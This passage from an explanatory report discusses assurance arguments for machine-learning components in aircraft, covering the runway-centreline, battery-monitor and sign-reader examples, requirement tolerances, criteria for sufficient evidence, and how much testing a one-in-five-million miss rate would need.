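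Defenders can reply that the argument shows where the number is missing. Every premise needs evidence, so a reviewer who checks the premise about mitigation will ask how many dangerous estimates the alert catches and find no answer. Later work on the battery monitor supports this reply, since the monitor's developers learned from the argument that their data could not fully support two of the three properties.

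The reply is convincing only if the premises and requirements are precise enough to expose the gap. The runway system's top-level requirement is to compute the angle between the aircraft and the centreline, with no limit on the error, so a network that is always 10 degrees off would meet it. The battery monitor's requirements were better because they set a tolerance of 1 percentage point around the 70 per cent health threshold. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) shows how to derive such limits for a similar taxiing system. It starts from the harm to avoid, leaving the runway or taxiway, and works down to requirements on the network's estimate of the aircraft's distance from the centreline.

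Reviewers also have to agree on how much evidence is enough. The Overarching Properties require the applicant to define criteria for evaluating the evidence but do not supply them. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) notes that qualities such as consistent claims and adequate evidence exist mainly in the minds of the people who write and evaluate assurance cases, and that nobody appears to have defined them systematically. GE has built software to collect evidence and plans to generate parts of an assurance case automatically. Daw and Holloway advise against automating these arguments until people understand what counts as sufficient reasoning for the new technology.

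The engineers of the sign reader could keep the required miss rate in the argument by stating it as a premise. For the version that steers the aircraft, the premise would be that the complete system misses at most one "no entry" sign in 5 million, the rate allowed for a hazardous failure condition. A reviewer could immediately see that 10,000 test images do not support this. To support the premise by testing alone, the engineers would need about 15 million independent encounters without a miss.
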